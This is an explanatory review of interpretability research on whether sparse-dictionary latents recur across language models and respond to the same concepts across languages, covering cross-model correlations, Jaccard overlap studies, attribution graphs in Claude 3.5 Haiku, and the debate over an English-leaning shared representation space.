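| Pythia latents compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries of the same Pythia model | Dictionary | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries of another Pythia model | Dictionary and model seed | 0.725 |
| Dictionaries of Mamba | Dictionary, model seed and architecture | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries | No real correspondence | Above 0.196 less than 1% of the time |

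Neurons averaged 0.291 between Pythia and Mamba, with a random baseline of 0.078. Latents therefore correspond much better than neurons across the two architectures, as they did between Anthropic's transformers.

The second row is the closest open counterpart of Anthropic's experiment, and its 0.725 is almost identical to Anthropic's 0.72. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic's figure is a median for one-layer models and the open figure is an average over all 12 layers of a larger model. But the result shows that similar agreement occurs in a much deeper model.

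The table also helps with the question that Anthropic's experiment left open. Retraining only the dictionaries lowers the average correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by another 0.044. These effects may not be additive, and Mamba's extra layers give it more candidate matches, but much of the apparent difference between models still seems to come from the dictionaries. For more than 60% of Pythia latents, the correlation with the best match in Mamba differed by less than 0.05 from the correlation with the best match in the second Pythia model.

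Matching latents also tended to occur at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. This is some evidence that the matches don't depend only on which words appear in the text.

Simple token detectors could still account for many of the best matches. A latent that fires on every occurrence of one token will correlate almost perfectly with a latent for the same token in any model that uses the same tokens. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a Mamba match above 0.95, but the correlations don't show how many of these are token detectors. The random baseline can't rule them out, because it randomizes the dictionary. A comparison with an untrained Mamba would test directly whether they explain the matches. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the correlation depends on the concept's complexity, so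 a pair with a lower correlation can be just as close in meaning as a pair with a higher one.

### Whether models arrange their latents alike

Even if individual latents differ, two models could place related concepts in similar positions relative to each other. Templeton and colleagues found groups of nearby, related latents in Sonnet, such as those related to San Francisco. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether different open models share such an arrangement. It compared eight pairs of models, including two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B.

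They first gave each latent in one model the latent with the highest activation correlation in the other. They then discarded pairs that fire most strongly on punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and kept a pair only if the two latents had at least one of their top five tokens in common. In the main analysis, they also removed pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. After that they ignored the activations and compared only the decoder directions of the remaining latents, with two measures:

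- **SVCCA** (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then looks for dimensions in the two models along which the paired latents have correlated positions. It allows each space to be rotated and stretched first.
- **RSA** (representational similarity analysis) calculates the distance between every two latents within each model. It then checks whether pairs that are far apart in one model also tend to be far apart in the other.

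Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, using random pairings of the same latents as a baseline. The SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but an RSA score of 0.195 is a weak correlation, so the distances between latents in one model only loosely predict those in the other. The strong agreement appears only after SVCCA linearly transforms each space to fit the other.

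Middle layers generally agreed best, and first-layer scores were never distinguishable from chance. For the two Llama models, Lan and colleagues compared only layer 25, a late one, where they kept 7% of the pairs and got an SVCCA score of 0.3.

They also compared groups of latents with related meanings. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group, and 32 latents for countries scored 0.72, compared with 0.14. The baselines are higher here because a few points are easier to line up by chance. For Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

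Removing the many-to-one pairs slightly raised the similarity scores, the opposite of the effect in the worked example, because the score here measures how well the two spaces line up. When several latents in one model are paired with the same latent in the other, their different positions are all matched to a single point, which tends to worsen the alignment.

Because of the filtering, Lan and colleagues' scores describe only the fifth or so of latents that already had a good partner, and can't be extended to the rest. The Gemma pairings also rest on only 22,500 tokens, in which a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. That is too few to match rare latents reliably, so the result mostly concerns common ones. The shared seed in Gemma Scope is less of a problem here, because the two Gemma models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so their latents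 can't have started from the same directions.

### What survives of the 2023 claim

Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents in Pythia-160M are shared between seeds, while Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation of 0.806 for the same model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the dictionaries differ in type and position, and Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a match. Even for the same dictionaries, the average similarity and the share of latents above a threshold would give different impressions. If half the latents had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

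Two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space but divide it into different latents. This explains how Lan and colleagues could find similar arrangements of features in different models even though dictionaries trained on a single model disagree about many individual latents.

Bricken and colleagues' measured finding, that many latents have a counterpart in another model that fires on much the same text, has held up. These matches occur far more often than chance would produce, even across different architectures. Their broader suggestion, that features have some existence beyond individual models, is plausible for the latents that recur. But it has only been tested so far on models that used the same tokens and mostly learned from similar text, so some of the agreement may reflect the text rather than a general tendency of language models.

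A stronger claim, that a dictionary lists the features a model uses and another run would produce the same list, has proved false for TopK dictionaries. It is closer to true for narrow ReLU dictionaries, but these reconstruct the activations less well. A latent is therefore better evidence about a model if it also appears in a second dictionary trained from a different seed. If it doesn't, the model may still represent the concept, but that particular direction could be an accident of training.

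## Concept features that respond in many languages

A feature is language-independent if it responds to a concept whatever language expresses it. Translating a sentence replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so a latent that only detects particular tokens should stop firing when the text switches from English to Korean, while one that captures a concept could keep firing. Anthropic reported language-independent features in Claude 3 Sonnet, based on examples. Other groups have since measured how much the active latents overlap between languages in open models.

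### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of Sonnet's latents are multilingual. They tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In all six sentences, it had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary.

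This is good evidence for that one latent. About 12 million latents in the dictionary are live, so the same one would not rank first six times by chance. Shared spelling doesn't explain the result either, because the Greek sentence transliterates "Golden Gate" into Greek letters, and the Russian and Vietnamese sentences translate the name.

This example is little evidence about the other latents, because Templeton and colleagues picked it for its clear meaning. A world-famous landmark is also a favourable case, since it is a single object that people write about in many languages. The paper doesn't report what fraction of the dictionary "many" refers to, so it could be a twentieth or most of it.

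### How to score the overlap

Measuring a rate usually requires texts with the same content in each language, because otherwise a difference in topic can look like a difference between languages. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models differ across languages, therefore uses FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professional translators have put into 200 languages. Several of the studies below use FLORES-200 or its extension, FLORES+.

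The usual score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of latents active on both texts by the number active on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This invented example lists the latents active at the end of "The river froze last night" in three languages, and at the end of the unrelated sentence "The minister resigned on Monday" in two of those languages.

| Text | Active latents |
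|---|---|
| River, English | full stop, past tense, freezing, rivers, night, English text |
| River, Spanish | full stop, past tense, freezing, rivers, reflexive verbs, Spanish text |
| River, Japanese | full stop, past tense, freezing, winter, verb-final clauses, Japanese text |
| Minister, Spanish | full stop, past tense, politics, resignations, weekdays, Spanish text |
| Minister, Japanese | full stop, past tense, politics, resignations, verb-final clauses, Japanese text |

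The English and Spanish river sentences share four of eight latents, for a score of 0.50. The Japanese version shares three of nine with each of the others, for a score of 0.33. The three pairs average 0.39. The English river sentence also scores 0.20 against either version of the minister sentence, because all these sentences end with a full stop and describe the past. Only the difference between 0.39 and 0.20 is evidence that the latents respond to the river sentence's meaning.

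The baseline must also compare sentences in different languages. The two Japanese sentences are unrelated, but they share four latents out of eight and score 0.50, as high as the best pair of translations. Subtracting the baseline can also hide language-independent latents. For example, a past-tense latent that works in three languages raises both scores equally, so it adds nothing to the difference.

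### Meaning across languages and scripts in Gemma 3

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) applied this score to 300 FLORES+ sentences from news, travel and children's educational texts. The score compares the latents active on the last token of each text. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384 latents at each of its 62 layers.

Researchers can use Serbian to separate script from language because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The study also includes English and Russian versions of each sentence, plus paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the wording. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

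| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

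The last two rows contain the main result. The dictionaries have an L0 of 10 to 20. If about 15 latents are active on each text, a score of 0.39 means the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about eight latents, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. At the layer with the most overlap, the average rises to 0.57, or about eleven shared latents.

Even the score of 0.13 for unrelated sentences is far above chance, since two random sets of 15 latents from 16,384 would hardly ever share one. Some of this background overlap probably comes from punctuation, since the last token of most sentences is presumably a full stop. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a manual check of the latents that several languages shared most consistently. Some fired on the punctuation at the end of a sentence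 in four to six languages, and others fired on the verb that introduces an answer. These latents are language-independent, but they respond to the structure of a text rather than its subject.

Karne's scores describe the latents active on a typical final token, so they also don't give the share of a dictionary's latents that are language-independent. A latent that fires often counts many times, and one that fires on none of the 300 sentences doesn't count.

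### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, covered more languages by studying grammar instead of whole sentences. They compared Llama 3 8B, trained on more than 90% English text, with Aya 23 8B, built to support 23 languages. For each model, they trained a Gated dictionary on the middle layer (layer 16), using 250 million tokens of The Pile.

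They used Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels for every word, so they didn't need parallel texts. For each language and each concept, such as past tense or feminine gender, they trained a linear probe to detect the concept from the model's activations. They then estimated how strongly each latent influenced the probe's output, kept the 32 most influential latents, and compared these lists across languages.

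The lists shared up to 50% of their distinct latents, or about 21 latents for two lists of 32. The overlap was larger for concepts found in more of the languages, such as number (singular or plural). One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

As a check, Brinkmann and colleagues compared lists for different concepts, using only latents that were influential in at least two languages. The average overlap was 13.9%, but some pairs overlapped much more, including masculine and singular at 40.6%, because many languages mark both on the same word, as French does with "il". The shared latents are therefore fairly, but not entirely, specific to their concepts.

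The 50% figure is a maximum, and most latents on the lists are less widely shared. The number of languages in which a latent is influential roughly follows a power law, with many latents influential in only a few languages and a small group influential in nearly all. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent could also be unusually multilingual.

Llama and Aya had similar amounts of overlap, with a few exceptions such as negation. Brinkmann and colleagues took this as evidence that a model doesn't need balanced training text to develop shared grammatical concepts. However, both dictionaries were trained on the same mostly English text, which could have made the two models look more alike than they are.

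### Latents that belong to one language

Dictionaries also contain latents that respond to a particular language, whatever the text is about. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used residual-stream dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, along with 100 sentences from FLORES-200 in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic.

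For each latent s and language L, they calculated

ν = (average activation of s in L) − (average activation of s in the other nine languages)

They ranked the latents by this score for each language. The top latent usually scored far above the rest, so a dictionary often represents a language mostly through one latent. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, latent 13788 activates strongly on Chinese and barely on the other languages.

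The score measures the size of the difference, not whether the latent is exclusive to a language. A latent that averages 100 in Spanish and 60 elsewhere scores 40, while one that averages 10 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere scores 10. Related languages can therefore share high-scoring latents. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish.

Gemma's language-specific latents respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as the current word. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences in one language, then replaced the final noun with its equivalent in another. After a Spanish beginning, the Spanish latents became more active on French and Korean nouns, especially in deeper layers, and the French and Korean latents became less active. The change was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

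Some of these features may respond to script more than to language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted FLORES+ sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters. They used dictionaries for the MLPs of two Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B. For each version of the text, they selected latents that fired mostly in one language, as measured by the entropy of their firing rates across languages.

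In Llama 3.2 1B, the latents selected for a language in its own script mostly had an overlap below 0.3 with those selected for the same language in Latin letters. The romanised text did not activate the English latents either, as the overlap with those was near zero. Scrambling the word order had much less effect. The overlap between normal and scrambled text often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages.

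This is compatible with Karne's finding that changing the script of Serbian affected the active latents less than any other change. Verma and colleagues selected latents tied to one language, while Karne counted every active latent. Suppose 15 latents are active on a sentence and two of them detect its language and script. If changing the script replaces those two and leaves the other 13, the overlap among language-specific latents is 0, but the overlap among all active latents is 13 out of 17, or 0.76. That is close to the 0.73 measured for Serbian.

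The texts also differed. Serbian is commonly written in two scripts, but models rarely see Hindi in the systematic romanisation that Verma and colleagues used. As Karne points out, romanising Hindi this way therefore changes both the script and how natural the text is. A language with one common script and one rare one could behave differently from Serbian.

### Names, numbers and tokens

Two translations can have latents in common because they share some tokens. Names and loanwords such as "hotel" often look identical in languages that use the Latin alphabet, and a year written in digits looks the same in English and Russian. News and travel sentences contain many of these. An unrelated sentence is an imperfect control because it usually contains different names and numbers. A stricter baseline would use a sentence with the same names and numbers but a different meaning.

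Shared words and names affect some comparisons more than others. English and Russian are a stronger test than French and Spanish, because most Russian words and names are written in a different alphabet. Shared names also matter less in Brinkmann and colleagues' study, because its probes detect grammar.

Tokenisation can also have the opposite effect, making languages look less alike. Models generally split words from less common languages into more tokens. Suppose a latent has an activation of 60 on the last token of a word and zero on every other token. Its average is 6 in a 10-token sentence but only 2 in a 30-token translation, even though it detects the concept equally well in both. This can distort averages such as those in Deng and colleagues' score and Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge check.

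Using only the last token avoids the averaging problem but misses any content that the model hasn't carried forward to that position. In Karne's comparison of Serbian scripts, the difference in token count had almost no correlation with the overlap. This largely rules out tokenisation as an explanation for that result, but the test covers only one language.

### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

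The dictionaries themselves may handle other languages badly. Gemma Scope did worst on Europarl, the European Parliament proceedings in The Pile, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected this was because its training text was mostly English. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't train a second set of dictionaries on more balanced text.

Brinkmann and colleagues measured the share of loss recovered with their dictionary for Llama 3 8B, separately for each language. The table gives the results.

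| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 92.9% |
| English | 92.6% |
| Indonesian | 92.1% |
| German | 90.3% |
| Dutch | 90.0% |
| Japanese | 87.6% |
| Finnish | 85.8% |
| Turkish | 85.2% |
| Chinese | 81.2% |

Training mostly on English doesn't harm the dictionary equally in every other language. Compared with English, it loses about two and a half times as much on Chinese but does slightly better on French. The Pile includes Europarl, so the dictionary was trained on some parliamentary French, but this can't explain the good result for Indonesian.

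Poor reconstruction also makes overlap scores harder to interpret. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that an analysis of a dictionary's latents misses whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A dictionary trained mostly on English may lack latents for what is specific to Turkish or Chinese. The latents that do fire on Turkish text would then disproportionately represent what Turkish shares with English, making the overlap look larger than it is in the model.

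The bias could also go the other way. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English weakly represent both the connections between languages and the features of less common languages. If so, such a dictionary might have a latent for the English form of a concept but miss the direction shared by all languages. Comparing two dictionaries for the same model, one trained on English and one on text balanced across languages, would show which effect is larger.

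The labels have a similar weakness, as those in Karne's test did not indicate that the latents' firing depended on language and script. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia label described the content of the text. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and they missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters.

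The factor of four probably overstates the problem, because the test included only latents that fired on English and Russian, which favours English over Serbian. The factor of 1.35 doesn't have this bias, since neither version of Serbian was used to select the latents. For someone monitoring text with a latent, a label such as "violent content" may be accurate in English but cover only part of the same content in Serbian.

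### Layers, model sizes and less common languages

In Gemma 3 27B, the overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak in the lower-middle layers, and then declines. The overlap between Serbian and Russian is high from the start and falls through the second half of the model. The decline is probably because later layers prepare the next token, which has to be in a particular language, though Karne treats this explanation as tentative. If Sonnet is similar, the middle layer Anthropic chose was a fairly good place to look for multilingual latents.

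Other models don't all follow this pattern. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* tested two Qwen models on reasoning problems and found that the shared fraction rose steadily with depth in both. The fraction was already high in Gemma. Differences in the texts and dictionaries could explain some of this disagreement.

A peak in similarity between languages in the middle layers also isn't enough to show shared meaning. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared activations for English sentences and their Finnish translations, without using a feature dictionary. The similarity rose sharply between layers 4 and 6 and fell after layer 22. But random pairs of English and Finnish sentences followed the same pattern, which means that much of the rise was unrelated to meaning.

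There is less evidence about the effect of model size. Karne found the same general pattern in Gemma 3 1B and 12B and in Llama-3.1-8B, so language-independent latents don't require a very large model. Verma and colleagues found that the separation between scripts persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, even though these models understood romanised text better than the smaller ones did. Neither result shows whether the share of language-independent latents grows with size, which would help in comparing these models with Sonnet.

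The effect of a language's frequency in the training text is also unclear. Serbian has the highest miss rates in Karne's study, which fits the idea that rarer languages are more weakly connected to shared concepts. But feature overlap doesn't simply depend on how closely related two languages are. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that in a model trained on text that was 90% English, the features for Chinese and Arabic overlapped by 86.6%, while those for French and German overlapped by 78.1%.

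Anthropic's general claim has held up in open models. Gemma and Llama have latents that respond to the same content or grammar in several languages, well beyond what unrelated sentences or concepts produce. But Anthropic didn't publish how often Sonnet's latents do this, so nobody can say whether they are more or less multilingual than those in open models.

The evidence for language-independent latents is strongest for languages with large amounts of text online. The 23 languages that Brinkmann and colleagues studied include all six from the Golden Gate Bridge check. They include Hindi but not Bengali, Tamil, or any language from sub-Saharan Africa. Deng and colleagues list the lack of low-resource languages as a limitation of their study. Serbian is the least common language with a controlled test of whether latents keep firing, and many latents fail that test.

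## Whether models compute with language-independent features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model released in October 2024, computes some answers with language-independent features. Language-specific features, it reported, matter mainly near the input and the output. This is a stronger claim than that a latent fires on the same content in English, French and Chinese. Such a latent may have no effect on what the model writes next, since the model could compute the answer separately in each language while the shared latent is also active.

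### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The English version ends with an opening quotation mark, just before the opposite of "small", so the next word should be "large" or "big".

The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph. A cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents replaces Haiku's MLPs, and each latent active on the prompt becomes a node. An arrow between two latents shows how much the first adds to the input of the second. For example, if the first latent has a value of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the second latent's input, the arrow has a weight of 2. They then removed the weakest nodes and grouped latents with related meanings by hand.

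The three graphs look similar. Some latents respond to the idea of smallness and others to the request for an opposite, and together they activate latents for largeness. Separate latents detect the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and steer the output towards a word in that language.

Of the 27 latents in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so the latents that most influenced the answer varied more between languages than the active latents did.

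The graphs also leave out an important step, because they take the model's attention patterns as given. In French, the latents for "opposite" seem to produce the concept of largeness by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

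### Three swaps inside Haiku

Because a graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested their account by changing activations in Haiku itself.

| Part changed | What they did | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Suppressed the "opposite" latents and activated "synonym" latents from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | Replaced latents for size with latents for heat from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
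| Language | Replaced the early latents that detect the language with those for another language | The same answer in the other language |

The first two swaps are the most informative because the new latents came from English prompts, but the French and Chinese prompts still produced French and Chinese answers. If Haiku handled opposites separately in each language, latents taken from English should have had no useful effect in French, or produced an English word.

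The operation swap needed an unnaturally strong intervention, which set the synonym latents to six times their value on the English synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times that value in all three languages. Such a strong intervention can show that a connection exists, but not how much Haiku normally relies on it. The swaps also tested only one sentence in three widely used languages, so they don't provide a success rate.

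### Moving words between prompts in open models

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether the open model Llama 2 7B handles concept and language separately. They used activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts and copies an activation vector from one run into the other. Patching needs no learned dictionary of features, so it avoids any errors a transcoder might introduce.

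In their first experiment, one prompt gave five examples of German words translated into Italian, then asked for the Italian for "book". The other did the same from French to Chinese and asked for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
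|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without patching |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied vector changes the language but not the concept. Llama therefore determines the output language before it moves the concept to the last token.

This result could mean that Llama represents the concept independently of language, or that it represents "book" as a specifically German word and has a separate route for translating German into each other language. To distinguish these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from five prompts, whose input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then inserted the average at the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt.

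Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared concept part c and a language part lᵢ. The average is then

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

If the language parts are perpendicular and each has length 1, their average is only about 0.45 long, while the concept part, c, keeps its full length. Averaging should therefore make the concept clearer. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that fits none of the translation routes.

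Averaging across languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than patching from a single prompt did. Averaging over different example words while keeping the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other open models: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also define the averaged concepts about as well as it did when prompted directly.

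These results are probabilities measured at each layer and averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, so there is no single success rate. The pairs cover only about 40 simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also note that Constanza Fierro and others found the opposite order in factual recall, where the concept enters before the language. The separation between concept and language therefore seems more general than the order in which Llama handles them.

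### Attribution graphs for open models

In May 2025, Anthropic announced open tools for making attribution graphs and reported using them to study multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which works with models of up to 14 billion weights. All four authors worked at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme, so their tests cover a new model but aren't independent of Anthropic.

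Their multilingual example is the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Using Gemma Scope's transcoders, they found separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish in Gemma 2 2B. When they set the Spanish latents to −2 times their original values during generation, the continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics".

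The language changed and the sport stayed the same, as the Haiku account predicts. But Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have disturbed more than the language. The example is also a single sampled continuation, and the intervention removes one language without supplying another. The example is therefore weaker evidence than the swaps in Haiku, and it doesn't test whether the operation is also separate from the language.

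Hanna and colleagues reproduced another Haiku result more fully. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma activates latents for Texas, an intermediate step the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers set these latents to −4 times their values and turned on latents for California at 10 times their values, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The method can therefore find steps that affect the output of a small open model, although this result also required strong interventions. Lin (2025) discusses the same example in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* and describes such results as fairly strong evidence for a proposed circuit, but not proof.

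*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from five organizations. One of these, Goodfire, reproduced a known GPT-2 mechanism for comparing numbers, but its results tentatively suggest that different kinds of dictionary may break down the same computation differently. The division between "Spanish" and "basketball" in Gemma could therefore partly reflect the transcoder. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs that trace attention, which would help researchers look for the step missing from Haiku's French graph.

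### Models trained on a known mix of languages

Abir Harrasse and others tested the shared middle layers more systematically in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained their own models, so they knew exactly how much text each model had seen in each language. Four models had 12 layers and learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally.

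The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model on equal amounts of text in each of five languages, which avoids the English-heavy dictionaries that complicate other studies. They scored each latent by the entropy of its firing across languages, from 0 if it fired for only one language to 1 if it fired equally for all five.

For every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English also showed it, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. The shared middle layers that Anthropic described in Haiku therefore also appear in open models and don't depend on English.

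The pattern was absent in a four-layer model, where every layer had a similar score. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop it. However, this model was also trained on different text, a set of translated stories, so depth may not be the only reason.

Changing the output language worked only partly. The researchers switched off late-layer latents for one language and inserted those for another, taken from a translated prompt. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but ranking it first usually required changing more latents or trying a range of strengths.

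Lindsey and colleagues had instead changed the language through early latents. Harrasse and colleagues found similar early latents on prompts with quotation marks, such as one asking for the opposite of "men", but not consistently on other text. Haiku's early language detectors may therefore depend partly on the form of the test sentence. The circuits for determiners, such as "the", were also mostly language-specific, so the shared middle layers don't handle every kind of word in the same way.

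The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the study's conclusion that shared processing is a fundamental architectural property of language models. That conclusion is too strong, because the study covered only five languages, its largest model had about a billion weights, and its shallowest models lacked the pattern.

### Whether the shared space leans towards English

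A shared space may still favor one language. The dispute over this began with Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Chris Wendler and others, used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to activations from earlier layers. On simple tasks in other languages, the middle layers pointed to the English word before later layers pointed to the correct word in the target language. Wendler and others preferred the explanation that Llama works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, although the result also looks as if Llama translates into English, finds the answer and translates back.

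This could happen without any translation. Suppose a shared latent for largeness adds 3 to the score of "large" and 2 to the score of the French "grand", and a later latent for French output adds another 2 to "grand". Halfway through the model, the logit lens would show "large", but the final answer would be "grand", by 4 to 3.

In Haiku's graphs, the shared latents for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words, while other languages relied more on latents for producing a word in a specific language. The English quotation mark's latents also raised the score of "large" indirectly, by suppressing latents that would have lowered it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku's representations are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output.

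Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger English influence in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They used the logit lens on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences and found that words with substantial meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also tried to change the models' output by adding a direction to the activations, and this worked better when the direction was computed from English text than from text in the language of the input and output.

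The three accounts make different predictions about these experiments:

| Experiment | Separate systems for each language | Neutral shared space | Shared space that leans towards English | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a concept from an English prompt into a French or Chinese one | Fails, or gives an English word | Works | Works | Worked in Haiku |
| Average a concept over several other languages | Worse translation | No worse | No worse | Better translation in six open models |
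| Steer with a direction computed in English instead of the text's language | Works less well | Works equally well | Works better | Worked better |
| Suppress the latents for the output language | No usable answer | No preference for English | English output | English output in one Gemma example |

The first two results are hard to reconcile with completely separate systems for each language, at least for simple concepts. But they can't show whether the shared space is neutral between languages. Dumas and colleagues averaged over five languages other than English. If Llama turned each word into something close to its English equivalent, the average would also be close to that equivalent.

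The last two experiments suggest a lean towards English, but neither is conclusive. A model trained mostly on English may produce a cleaner direction from English text because it handles English better, so Schut and colleagues' result could reflect the quality of the direction rather than the nature of the space. In the Gemma example, the prompt contains a name that is the same in English, which could encourage an English continuation.

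Harrasse and colleagues' models vary in how much of their training data is English. In these models, a few language-specific latents fire on more than half of all tokens in their language. The dominant language has fewer of these latents, as one would expect if it is the default and needs less marking. As the share of English grew, the overlap between the other languages' specific latents and the English ones rose from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%, which doesn't fit the idea that they all connect through English.

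The evidence best supports the view that languages share a representation space biased towards the dominant language in the training text, especially near the output. This sharing doesn't require English. It is still unclear how much the bias affects which answer a model chooses, and not just which word it uses to express that answer.

### Whether larger models share more

Anthropic also claimed that larger models share more features between languages. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which latents fired anywhere in each version. They measured the overlap between versions with the Jaccard index, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially when Chinese was compared with either of the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of shared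 features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

The evidence that larger models share more features across languages comes from one comparison between two closed models. The models may differ in training text as well as size, and each needs its own dictionary of features. If the smaller model's dictionary missed more of the shared features, its measured overlap would be too low. The result could also change if one dictionary splits concepts more finely than the other, because a feature for largeness that is split into English and French versions no longer counts as shared.

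The open studies described here, including Karne's study of several sizes of Gemma 3, don't settle the question. Dumas and colleagues found separable concepts in both the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, but they didn't measure what proportion of each model's features is shared. The difference between Harrasse and colleagues' 4-layer and 12-layer models is in the expected direction, but those models learned from different text.

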